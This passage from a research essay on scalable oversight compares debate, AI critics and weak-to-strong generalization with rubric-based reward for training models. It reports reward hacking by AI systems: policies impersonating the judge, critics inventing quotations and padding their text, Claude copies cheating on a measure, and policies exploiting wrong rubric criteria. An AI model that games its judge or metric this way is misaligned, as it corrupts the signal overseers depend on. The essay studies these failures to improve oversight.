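| Practitioners alone | 50 |
| A model alone | 62 |
| A model, with practitioners accepting or rejecting each criterion | 70 |
| Specialists | 75 |

Here AI help closes (70 − 50)/(75 − 50), or 80%, of the gap between practitioners and specialists. The model alone, at 62, would have closed 48% of it, so the practitioners' review accounts for only 8 of the 20 points gained. If the third score were also 62, the practitioners would have added nothing, and the model would in effect have been supervising the policy alone.

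## Debate compared with rubrics

An AI critic can help a person judge a finished answer, but it may also report flaws that don't exist. Debate adds an opponent that can rebut false criticisms. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge, who may know much less than the models do, picks the one that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The models can give the same answer, so neither has to defend an answer it would not have given.

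A 70-year-old woman, for example, needs a treatment plan for swollen ankles. She takes a tablet for high blood pressure and lithium for bipolar disorder. Before seeing any plan, a physician writes a 10-point rubric that gives 4 points for prescribing a water tablet to drain the fluid, 3 for testing the kidneys, and 3 for seeing the patient again within two weeks.

A routine plan does all three and scores 10/10. A second plan lowers the dose of the blood pressure tablet instead of adding a drug, because the swelling began three weeks after the patient started the tablet, which often has this side effect. This plan scores 6/10. It is the better plan, partly because some water tablets can raise lithium to a poisonous level, but the physician hadn't thought of it.

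In a debate, the model that proposed the second plan could cite the date the patient started the tablet. Its opponent might object that her blood pressure will rise on a lower dose. The proposer could reply that her last six readings were well below the target. The physician then only has to look up the readings, and doesn't need to have foreseen any of the argument.

Debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, as Irving and colleagues put it. They regard this as an open question that experiments have to settle for each kind of task.

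### How a short debate can settle a long question

A full case for the second plan might cover every drug the patient could take and everything that could go wrong with each. A debate covers a single line of that argument, because each side attacks only the point where it thinks the other is weakest.

Irving and colleagues use the theory of computation to show which problems debate could let a judge settle in principle. Without debate, she can solve some problems herself and check solutions to others that she can't solve, as with a sudoku. If both debaters play perfectly, she can also settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger. It contains everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes.

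One of their examples is counting primes. Say Alice, one of the debaters, claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. She must also give the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob, her opponent, says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge, who has done nothing harder than addition until then, checks whether it is prime.

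The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and concerns which answers a debate can certify. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) cautions against concluding that a human could supervise models that solve such problems. The paper argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning, since the aim is to train a model that gives the right answers.

### Flaws that neither side can find

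Bob can reliably win a debate only if he knows which part of Alice's argument is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where he can't know. Alice claims that a huge number is prime. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't, but nobody has a fast way to find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one does, but he has to guess which, and if he guesses wrong, Alice wins.

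Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also occurred in experiments with debate. For example, a bad treatment plan could be accepted if the case for it depended on 200 claims about the patient's blood chemistry, one of them false.

In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, but doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks one claim for closer examination and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She gains if she is right about the direction and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to the size of his error.

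If one of the ten ranges contains a factor, Bob can reject Alice's conclusion by insisting that one of them does, while giving each range a 90% chance of containing none. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range without one, where his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that range in the same way, his error shrinks to about one point. She therefore gains very little from a flawed argument when she can't find the flaw herself.

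Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this with not much more computing power than Alice, as long as she divides each claim into only a few parts. But an honest Alice can count on winning only if she can answer every question that her argument raises, and if the argument is stable:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any one supporting claim is wrong, and a low ρ means the argument is robust to such errors. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4. For an argument with ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, because a 1% chance of error in each step can mean a 10% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

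If the only arguments for a good treatment plan are fragile, the protocol rejects the plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't tell a fragile argument for a true claim from one for a false claim. (A revision of July 2026 corrects an error in their main theorem, which came from an earlier definition of stability.)

The theory also treats human judgement of the simplest claims as the truth. If all physicians wrongly believe that drug A is better than drug B, debate helps only when the argument reaches a claim they judge correctly, such as how many patients died in each group of a trial.

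It is unclear whether training can produce debaters who behave as the theorem requires. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long stories, and report that the pair learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. They attribute this to how such models learn, not to the models' size. But the models had only a billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about larger ones. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes another protocol, aimed at tasks whose answers no program can check.

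### When a critic helps the judge

The first experiments weakened the judge by hiding information from it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had two programs debate which digit an image showed by taking turns revealing its pixels, six in total. The right answer won 88.9% of the time, whereas a judge that saw six random pixels without a debate named the right digit 59.4% of the time.

Later experiments used language models and long stories. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training the debaters raised the accuracy of a judge without access to the story by 4 percentage points. Training a single model to persuade the judge, an arrangement called consultancy, brought no such gain.

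Debate helps less when the judge can see everything the debaters can. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) review two studies from 2024 with different results. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who couldn't see the evidence, but helped less when they could. Kenton and colleagues gave weak judges the full problem in maths, coding and logic, and found little or no gain over consultancy. Some of debate's success in the first study probably came from debaters quoting passages that the judge hadn't read. The case where the judge sees everything matters more for rubrics, because the judge has the whole answer but may still not understand it.

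Elasky and colleagues tested that situation with newer models. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The last column of the table gives the improvement over consultancy on macro-F1, a score that counts right and wrong solutions equally:

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from the critic |
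|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 |

The last two differences could be due to chance. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the pattern, since the first and fourth pairs have almost the same gap. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the judges checked less once a critic joined in, and accepted its opinion as evidence. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs.

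Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions, which is the more harmful mistake in training because it rewards bad work. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

A wider gap still seems to make oversight harder in general. Elasky and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, which compared debate with three other contests between an overseer and a stronger system, such as finding a hidden flaw in code. For a given difference in playing strength, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four contests as the stronger system improved.

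### Training against an opponent

These tests mostly measured whether debate helps a judge label answers. Rubrics used as a training reward face a harder test, because a policy can find weaknesses in its judge over hundreds of training steps. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested debate under the same kind of training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

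The policy, a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to solve competition-style maths problems. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, never saw the correct answers. It voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the policy model also acted as a critic, which argued against the solution before the vote and was rewarded with the share of votes against it.

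Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points).

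The gain of two percentage points is small. Staying near peak performance is more valuable, especially on open-ended tasks, where a laboratory may not know when to stop training.

Debate also created a new kind of reward hacking. In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length. The researchers had to limit the critic to 50 to 150 words, which may also have kept it from explaining subtle errors. It still used bold type and capitals, and it invented quotations when the researchers deliberately weakened the judge. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

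In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the DeepMind experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a lawyer who must argue a case whatever its merits. They can tolerate a critic that lies because only the policy's first answer matters after training. That is reasonable as long as the lies don't teach the policy to give worse answers.

In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to classify solutions accurately when that was its only job, but made slow progress when it had to persuade the judge of the right verdict. A model that can identify the danger of lithium might likewise fail to convince a physician, or an AI judge, to take it seriously.

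Showing the judge two solutions side by side didn't help either, and the policy learned to exploit that setup faster than the ordinary one. Lawyers ranked documents much better by comparing them than by rubric score, but nobody was training a model to win those comparisons.

### Criteria before the answer, objections after it

The physician's rubric gives a routine plan 10/10 whichever water tablet it prescribes. In a debate, a critic can point out the danger of lithium poisoning if the plan prescribes the wrong one. Debate can therefore use knowledge that the physician lacks, as long as one of the models has it and she can check the claim. A fixed rubric can do this only through an open criterion such as "treats the cause of the swelling", which leaves the judge to work out the cause.

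Debate can also miss the danger. In the DeepMind experiment, one model played both sides. If that model doesn't know about lithium, neither side will mention it. A rubric written by someone else at least adds outside knowledge.

Having people judge every debate takes about as long as having them grade every answer. For Gunjal and colleagues' 20,000 medical prompts, judging would again take nearly 27,000 hours per pass, at five minutes per debate. Writing the rubrics would take 20,000 hours in all, at an hour each. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human verdicts instead. If 6,000 judged debates were enough to train it, people would need only 500 hours to judge them.

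Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to give the verdicts, and people to design the rules of the debate and audit the results. This takes almost no expert time per answer, but the models then have to supply almost all the knowledge about any particular patient.

To apply the physician's rubric, the judge only has to check whether the plan prescribes a water tablet, but to judge the debate, it has to decide whether a lower dose is safe, unless the debaters can reduce that question to a simple fact such as a blood pressure reading. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) uses maths for its tests because people can often check one alleged error when they can't verify the whole solution. Even in maths, qualified human judges were the scarcest resource.

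Medical plans often involve questions that facts alone can't settle. The patient may prefer mild swelling to another month of appointments, and no reading will show whether a plan gives that preference enough weight. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on such questions.

A mistaken rubric criterion affects every answer to its prompt, but anyone can read it, and it only has to be corrected once. A debate can go wrong differently each time, and an expert has to read many transcripts to notice a pattern. Irving and colleagues also worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept arguments for what one already believes. If the physician always prescribes water tablets for swelling, a debater defending the routine plan starts with an advantage. An unusual plan also gives a critic more to attack, so debate might teach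 a policy to be conventional, as a rubric does.

### Arguing about the criteria

Debate and rubrics could work together, with the rubric providing expert knowledge and debaters arguing over how to apply it. The debaters could start with whether an answer meets a criterion. *Judging the Judges* (2026) examines training runs that used two AI judges and excluded answers on which they disagreed. This removed about a quarter of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini was the more lenient judge in nearly all of those cases.

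One rubric required the answer to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The answer concluded that overriding the refusal could be justified, yet GPT-4o-mini was much more lenient about it than the other judge. Debate suits this case because a critic could have quoted the criterion alongside the offending sentence, and a judge needs no medical knowledge to see that the two contradict each other. The critic would still have a reason to dispute every point, so the researchers would have to check that judges didn't start marking met criteria as unmet.

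Debaters could also dispute whether a criterion is sound. The model with the better plan for swollen ankles could argue that this patient shouldn't get a water tablet. If it won, the judge would remove that criterion's 4 points from the rubric, and the plan would score 6/6. The change would have to apply to every answer in the group, since training compares their scores.

But a policy that misses a criterion would always gain by having it removed. If the judge were easy to persuade, the policy would learn to argue against rubrics instead of improving its answers. It would be safer to have an expert make the final decision whenever a challenge persuaded the judge. If debaters successfully challenged one criterion in 5% of the 20,000 rubrics, and an expert spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take about 170 hours. The physician would then see the case against her own criterion before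 deciding whether to keep it.

### A fair test of the two

No published study appears to have used both debate and per-item rubrics on the same tasks, or to have trained a model by debate on open-ended tasks. Kenton and colleagues leave such training to future work.

A fair comparison would train four versions of the same policy with the same medical prompts, AI judge and amount of compute. One version would use the judge alone, one would add rubrics, one would add a critic, and one would let the critic dispute the rubrics. General practitioners would spend equal hours on each of the last three, writing criteria or auditing debates. At several points during training, specialists who had no part in it would compare the resulting plans without knowing which version produced them.

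The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of judges. Some prompts should have a good solution that practitioners usually overlook but recognise when they see it, like the lower dose for swollen ankles. Others should involve a belief that most practitioners hold but specialists know is wrong. The rest should be ordinary cases.

Rubrics would probably do best on ordinary cases, where practitioners can list most of what a good plan needs. Debate should do better on cases with an overlooked solution, because its critic can respond to a plan that nobody expected. If debate lost there too, it would add little to rubrics in medicine. Cases where practitioners share a false belief would be the hardest for both methods, and would test whether good arguments change practitioners' minds more often than bad ones do.

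## Weak-to-strong generalization compared with rubrics

AI critics and debate are meant to improve the supervisor's judgement. Weak-to-strong generalization leaves that judgement unchanged and relies on a more capable model learning the right thing from flawed supervision. Rubric writers rely on something similar when they write for a model with more expertise than they have.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested the idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model to stand in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman system. They trained the small model on correct labels for half of their data. It then labelled the other half, with some mistakes, and they trained the large model on those labels alone. They also trained a second copy of the large model on correct labels to set a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the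 gap between the small model's score and this ceiling that the large model closed when trained on the small model's labels.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest. Students beat their teachers in almost every pairing, but by very different amounts:

| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | What helped |
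|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own verdicts |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, but above 40% for some small gaps | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

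The last task is the closest to grading open-ended work, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues measured how well the student predicted preferences, but they didn't use those predictions as a reward to train another model.

### An ability the student already has

A student model can do better than the labels it learned from. Burns and colleagues suggest this is because a large model can often already tell a correct science answer from an incorrect one, so the labels only have to show it which ability to use. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes this as the usual assumption in weak-to-strong research, and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a mathematical version for reward learning. Rubric training may draw out existing knowledge in much the same way.

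The student also has trouble copying mistakes it can't predict. If the teacher's errors follow no pattern, the simplest rule that fits most labels is the correct one. In the OpenAI experiments, larger students repeated fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends an earlier theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, puts a minimum on the student's improvement:

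student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

If the teacher's error is 10 and the disagreement between student and teacher is 3 on the same scale, the student's error is at most 7. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has no guaranteed improvement, so the gain comes from what the student fails to learn. Other theories also need something to limit how closely the student copies its teacher. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes one in which the student can't fit the teacher's mistakes at all. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), others penalise complicated solutions more heavily in the student or stop its training early.

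Burns and colleagues encouraged disagreement deliberately with an auxiliary confidence loss. It trains the student towards a mixture of the teacher's label and the student's own verdict:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's verdict

Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct, but the student classifies it as correct. If α is 0.75, the highest value used for the largest students, the training target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training then mostly reinforces the student's prediction instead of reversing it. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%.

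The method strengthens the student's verdicts whether or not they are right, and with smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training. It also relied on knowing that about half the answers in each batch were correct. Researchers can arrange that balance for yes-or-no questions, but there is no obvious equivalent for treatment plans.

A small experiment with images gives some evidence against the explanation that the students did well only because their training text already contained people's answers to similar questions. AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labelled pictures for a student built on a model that had learned from images without any labels. The student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 42%. So a student doesn't always need to have seen the task in text before, although classifying pictures is very different from planning research.

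### Whether the gains carry over

More recent studies have found that a student can do well on the data it trained on but much worse elsewhere. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters label pairs of answers for students of 8 billion. They tested each student on new pairs from the same collection, then on other collections meant to measure the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

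One student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the collection it had trained on, but by only 0.52 on another. A different student had a PGR of 1,537.5% on its own collection but did slightly worse than its teacher on a new one. Its PGR was so high because the ceiling was barely different from the teacher, and dividing a small change by that tiny gap gives a very large percentage.

Le and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising the student when its internal representations moved too far from those it had before training. Their method came first or tied for first in 41 of 60 comparisons. But one student that had improved on its own collection fell 2.61 points below its teacher on another.

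A success at Anthropic may have had the same weakness. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods on chat data, with a teacher of half a billion parameters and a student of 4 billion, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Copies of Claude then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 0.97. But Anthropic reports that the copies cheated on the measure in unexpected ways, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

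Work on tasks with many steps is more encouraging. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), a strong model learned from a weaker model's attempts at simulated shopping and household chores. The researchers arranged the attempts in a tree and searched it for the best combinations of steps. The strong model's average reward was over 11% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. But legal advice lacks the clear measure of success that a shopping task has, so a similar search over pieces of legal advice would need a judge to decide which were good.

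### Mistakes that are easy to predict

The main objection to weak-to-strong generalization is that human errors may be much easier to copy than a small model's errors. Physicians who all wrongly favor drug A will make the same mistake every time. A language model that has read their textbooks can predict what they will say, so it may learn to repeat their opinions instead of using what it knows about the drugs.

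Burns and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and their experiments support it. They made several sets of labels with the same number of mistakes in different places. Students often kept improving throughout training when the mistakes were random, but quickly learned to repeat them when they fell on the longest questions, which is an easy pattern to learn. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) addresses the related problem of choosing weak supervisors by what the student inherits from them.

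In a more extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to each question that gave the teacher's opinion and asked for the student's. This made the teacher trivial to copy, and the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. Real supervisors don't attach their opinions to every question, but a model that can predict those opinions might copy them anyway.

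How much this matters with real human errors is uncertain. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that studies generally assume clean data, while in practice both the teacher and the data often have systematic biases. *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that confident but wrong labels can completely destabilise a student when its test questions differ from its training questions. It proposes that the student learn when to trust its teacher.

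### One wrong criterion among ten

Rubrics from a weak author have these problems too, but a mistake can have a larger effect in reinforcement learning than in training on labels. Suppose the lawyer who missed the new law on deposits helps to train two copies of a model that can already state that law correctly. She is right about nine of ten points of tenancy law, but she still thinks a tenant has two years to sue, when the limit is now three.

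For the first copy, she marks ten statements as true or false, and the model learns to predict her marks. Let a be how strongly it relies on its own knowledge of the law, and b how strongly it has learned to make an exception for the time limit. Training reduces this loss:

loss = 9·ln(1 + e^(−a)) + ln(1 + e^(a − b))

The first term covers the nine correct marks and the second covers the wrong one. If a and b start at zero, a rises eight times as fast as b, because nine marks push it up and one pushes it down. The probability that the model gives the correct verdict on the time limit therefore rises at first, from 50% to about 73%, even though the lawyer marked that statement wrongly. Once the model fits the nine correct marks closely, they have little further effect, and the wrong mark brings the probability back down. After about four times as long as it took to reach the peak, the model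 is more likely than not to repeat her mistake.

Stopping near the peak would avoid the error, but the lawyer has no correct labels she could use to find it. In the OpenAI experiments, stopping at the peak would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on language questions, but finding the peak required the correct answers.

Early stopping can't help if the model is good at predicting what lawyers say. Those predictions fit all ten marks, whereas the model's own knowledge fits nine and contradicts one. If the model can learn to rely on either, its reliance on lawyers' opinions initially grows 1.25 times as fast as its reliance on its own knowledge, so it favours the two-year limit from the first training step.

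For the second copy, the lawyer turns the same ten points into a rubric, with one point for each. The policy states the wrong two-year limit in only 1% of its answers, but training pushes it more strongly towards this error as it gets better at everything else. When answers meet each of the nine sound criteria about half the time, an answer with the wrong limit would get an average advantage of about +0.6. Once nearly every answer meets all nine, an answer with the correct limit scores 9/10 and one with the wrong limit scores 10/10. If only one answer in a group of 16 has the wrong limit, its advantage is then about +3.9.

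The policy doesn't read the rubric, so it has to come across the mistake by accident. At a rate of 1%, about one group in seven contains it. To see how it spreads, imagine that in each round the policy writes six answers per prompt and learns to imitate the one with the highest score:

| Round | Answers with the wrong limit |
|---|---|
| Start | 1% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 4 | Nearly 100% |

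Real reinforcement learning takes smaller steps, but it keeps sampling new answers from a policy that has already moved towards the mistake. A single round of selection does far less harm. The fine-tuned model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, whose answers stayed appropriate, was trained on about 26,000 published answers, each the best of six. Nobody repeated the selection with answers from the improved model.

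Training on labels also limits the damage from the teacher's errors. On questions like those it trained on, a student that copies every label ends up about as wrong as its teacher. A policy trained on a rubric can end up worse than the rubric's author, because it writes new answers and can find some that meet her criteria in ways she would reject, such as the padded medical answers that scored well on rubrics.

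### Verdicts are not answers

Labels aren't necessarily a safer replacement for rubrics. A model that has learned to recognise good legal advice still has to learn to write it. The usual next step is to use that model as the reward, and training will then push the policy to exploit the model's mistakes, as it does with a rubric's. Burns and colleagues leave open whether a student that learned from weak labels would withstand this optimization.

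Imitating complete answers avoids the search, but it can go badly wrong. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Qwen3-32B learned to imitate the ideal answers supplied with HealthBench, and its score on the benchmark's hardest questions fell from 19.9% to 0.04%. With reinforcement learning on the physicians' rubrics, the score rose from 14.7% to 44.6% when a fixed copy of the model did the judging, and to 50.0% when the policy judged itself. (The starting scores differ because the researchers used different judges and settings.)

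Before training, the model scored its own answers at 28.8%, while GPT-4.1 scored them at 14.7%. Higher scoring does little harm if it raises every score in a group equally, since the training algorithm subtracts the group's average. Physicians wrote the rubrics, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of bad criteria.

Some systems combine imitation with rubric rewards. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a model first learns to imitate selected pieces of writing, then writes new ones for about 4,000 other prompts and trains on their rubric scores. The model also gets the rubric before it writes. This should help it meet sound criteria sooner, but it could also meet a mistaken criterion without having to come across it by chance.

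### Rubrics from weaker authors

The closest experiments compare rubric authors of different strength, but none is clearly weaker than the policy. In the comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, a tenfold increase in the rubric author's size made almost no difference. The trained policy scored 31.9% with rubrics from a Qwen model of its own size, 31.1% with rubrics from a 32-billion-parameter model and 32.7% with rubrics from a 72-billion-parameter model.

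That is mildly encouraging for weak authors, although a stronger model did the judging. Another of their results suggests that weighting criteria badly may not do much harm. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, so omitting criteria may do more harm than weighting them badly.

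Other work finds that a rubric's author matters more. *RubricArmor* (2026) trained three small policies on rubrics from several automatic rubric writers. All the rubrics improved the policies, but those from the paper's own writer, which it rates as the best, led on 13 of 15 measures. Mehta and colleagues cite a study in which human-written rubrics were about 27 percentage points more accurate than model-written ones, with the same judge. Neither result shows what happens when the policy is more expert than every rubric author.

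### A test with authors of graded ability

No published study appears to have had people at different skill levels write rubrics for a policy stronger than all of them. A suitable experiment could use medical prompts, with rubrics written by first-year medical students, final-year students and newly qualified doctors. The policy would have to give better answers than any of these groups. Specialists who know more than the policy would score the results but take no part in the training.

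Before training, the researchers would measure how well each author answers the prompts, chooses the better of two answers and writes criteria. Authors who answer equally well may write very different rubrics. All authors would have the same amount of time, and none would have reference answers, AI help or access to the policy's answers, since any of these could give them knowledge they don't have.

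A strong judge could bring in knowledge as well, so the main test should use a judge no more capable than the authors. A second run with a stronger judge would show how much of the benefit comes from the judge. Training the same policy on different versions of the rubrics would separate other effects:

| Rubrics used in training | What they would help to show |
|---|---|
| The authors' own | Whether weak authors can improve a stronger policy |
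| The same, after specialists delete the wrong criteria | How much the authors' mistakes cost |
| The same, with as many random mistakes in place of the real ones | Whether shared mistakes do more harm than scattered ones |
| The policy's own | Whether the authors add anything |
| The specialists' | How much the policy could have gained |

The PGR should be measured from the untrained policy's score. Suppose specialists give the first-year students' answers 40 points, the untrained policy's answers 70, and the answers of a policy trained on specialists' rubrics 85. If the students' score were the baseline, as the weak supervisor's was in the OpenAI experiments, the policy would have a PGR of (70 − 40)/(85 − 40), or 67%, before any training. With the untrained policy as the baseline, students' rubrics that raised its score to 76 would close 6 of the 15 points, a PGR of 40%.

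The specialists should score the policy at regular intervals, including on prompts unlike those in training, because Le and colleagues' student models often did well only on familiar data. The rubric writers would have to decide when to stop training without seeing these scores.

The same authors could also spend the same number of hours choosing between pairs of the policy's answers, and another copy of the policy could learn to imitate the answers they chose. If weak authors can recognise better answers than they can describe, this copy should do better than the one trained on their rubrics. A final version of the experiment could give the policy rubrics from all the authors without saying who wrote which. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a strong model that learned from several weak ones usually came to rely most on the best of them without being told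 which it was. Using medical students who share a textbook as the authors would be a harder test, because their shared mistakes could look like agreement on the truth.
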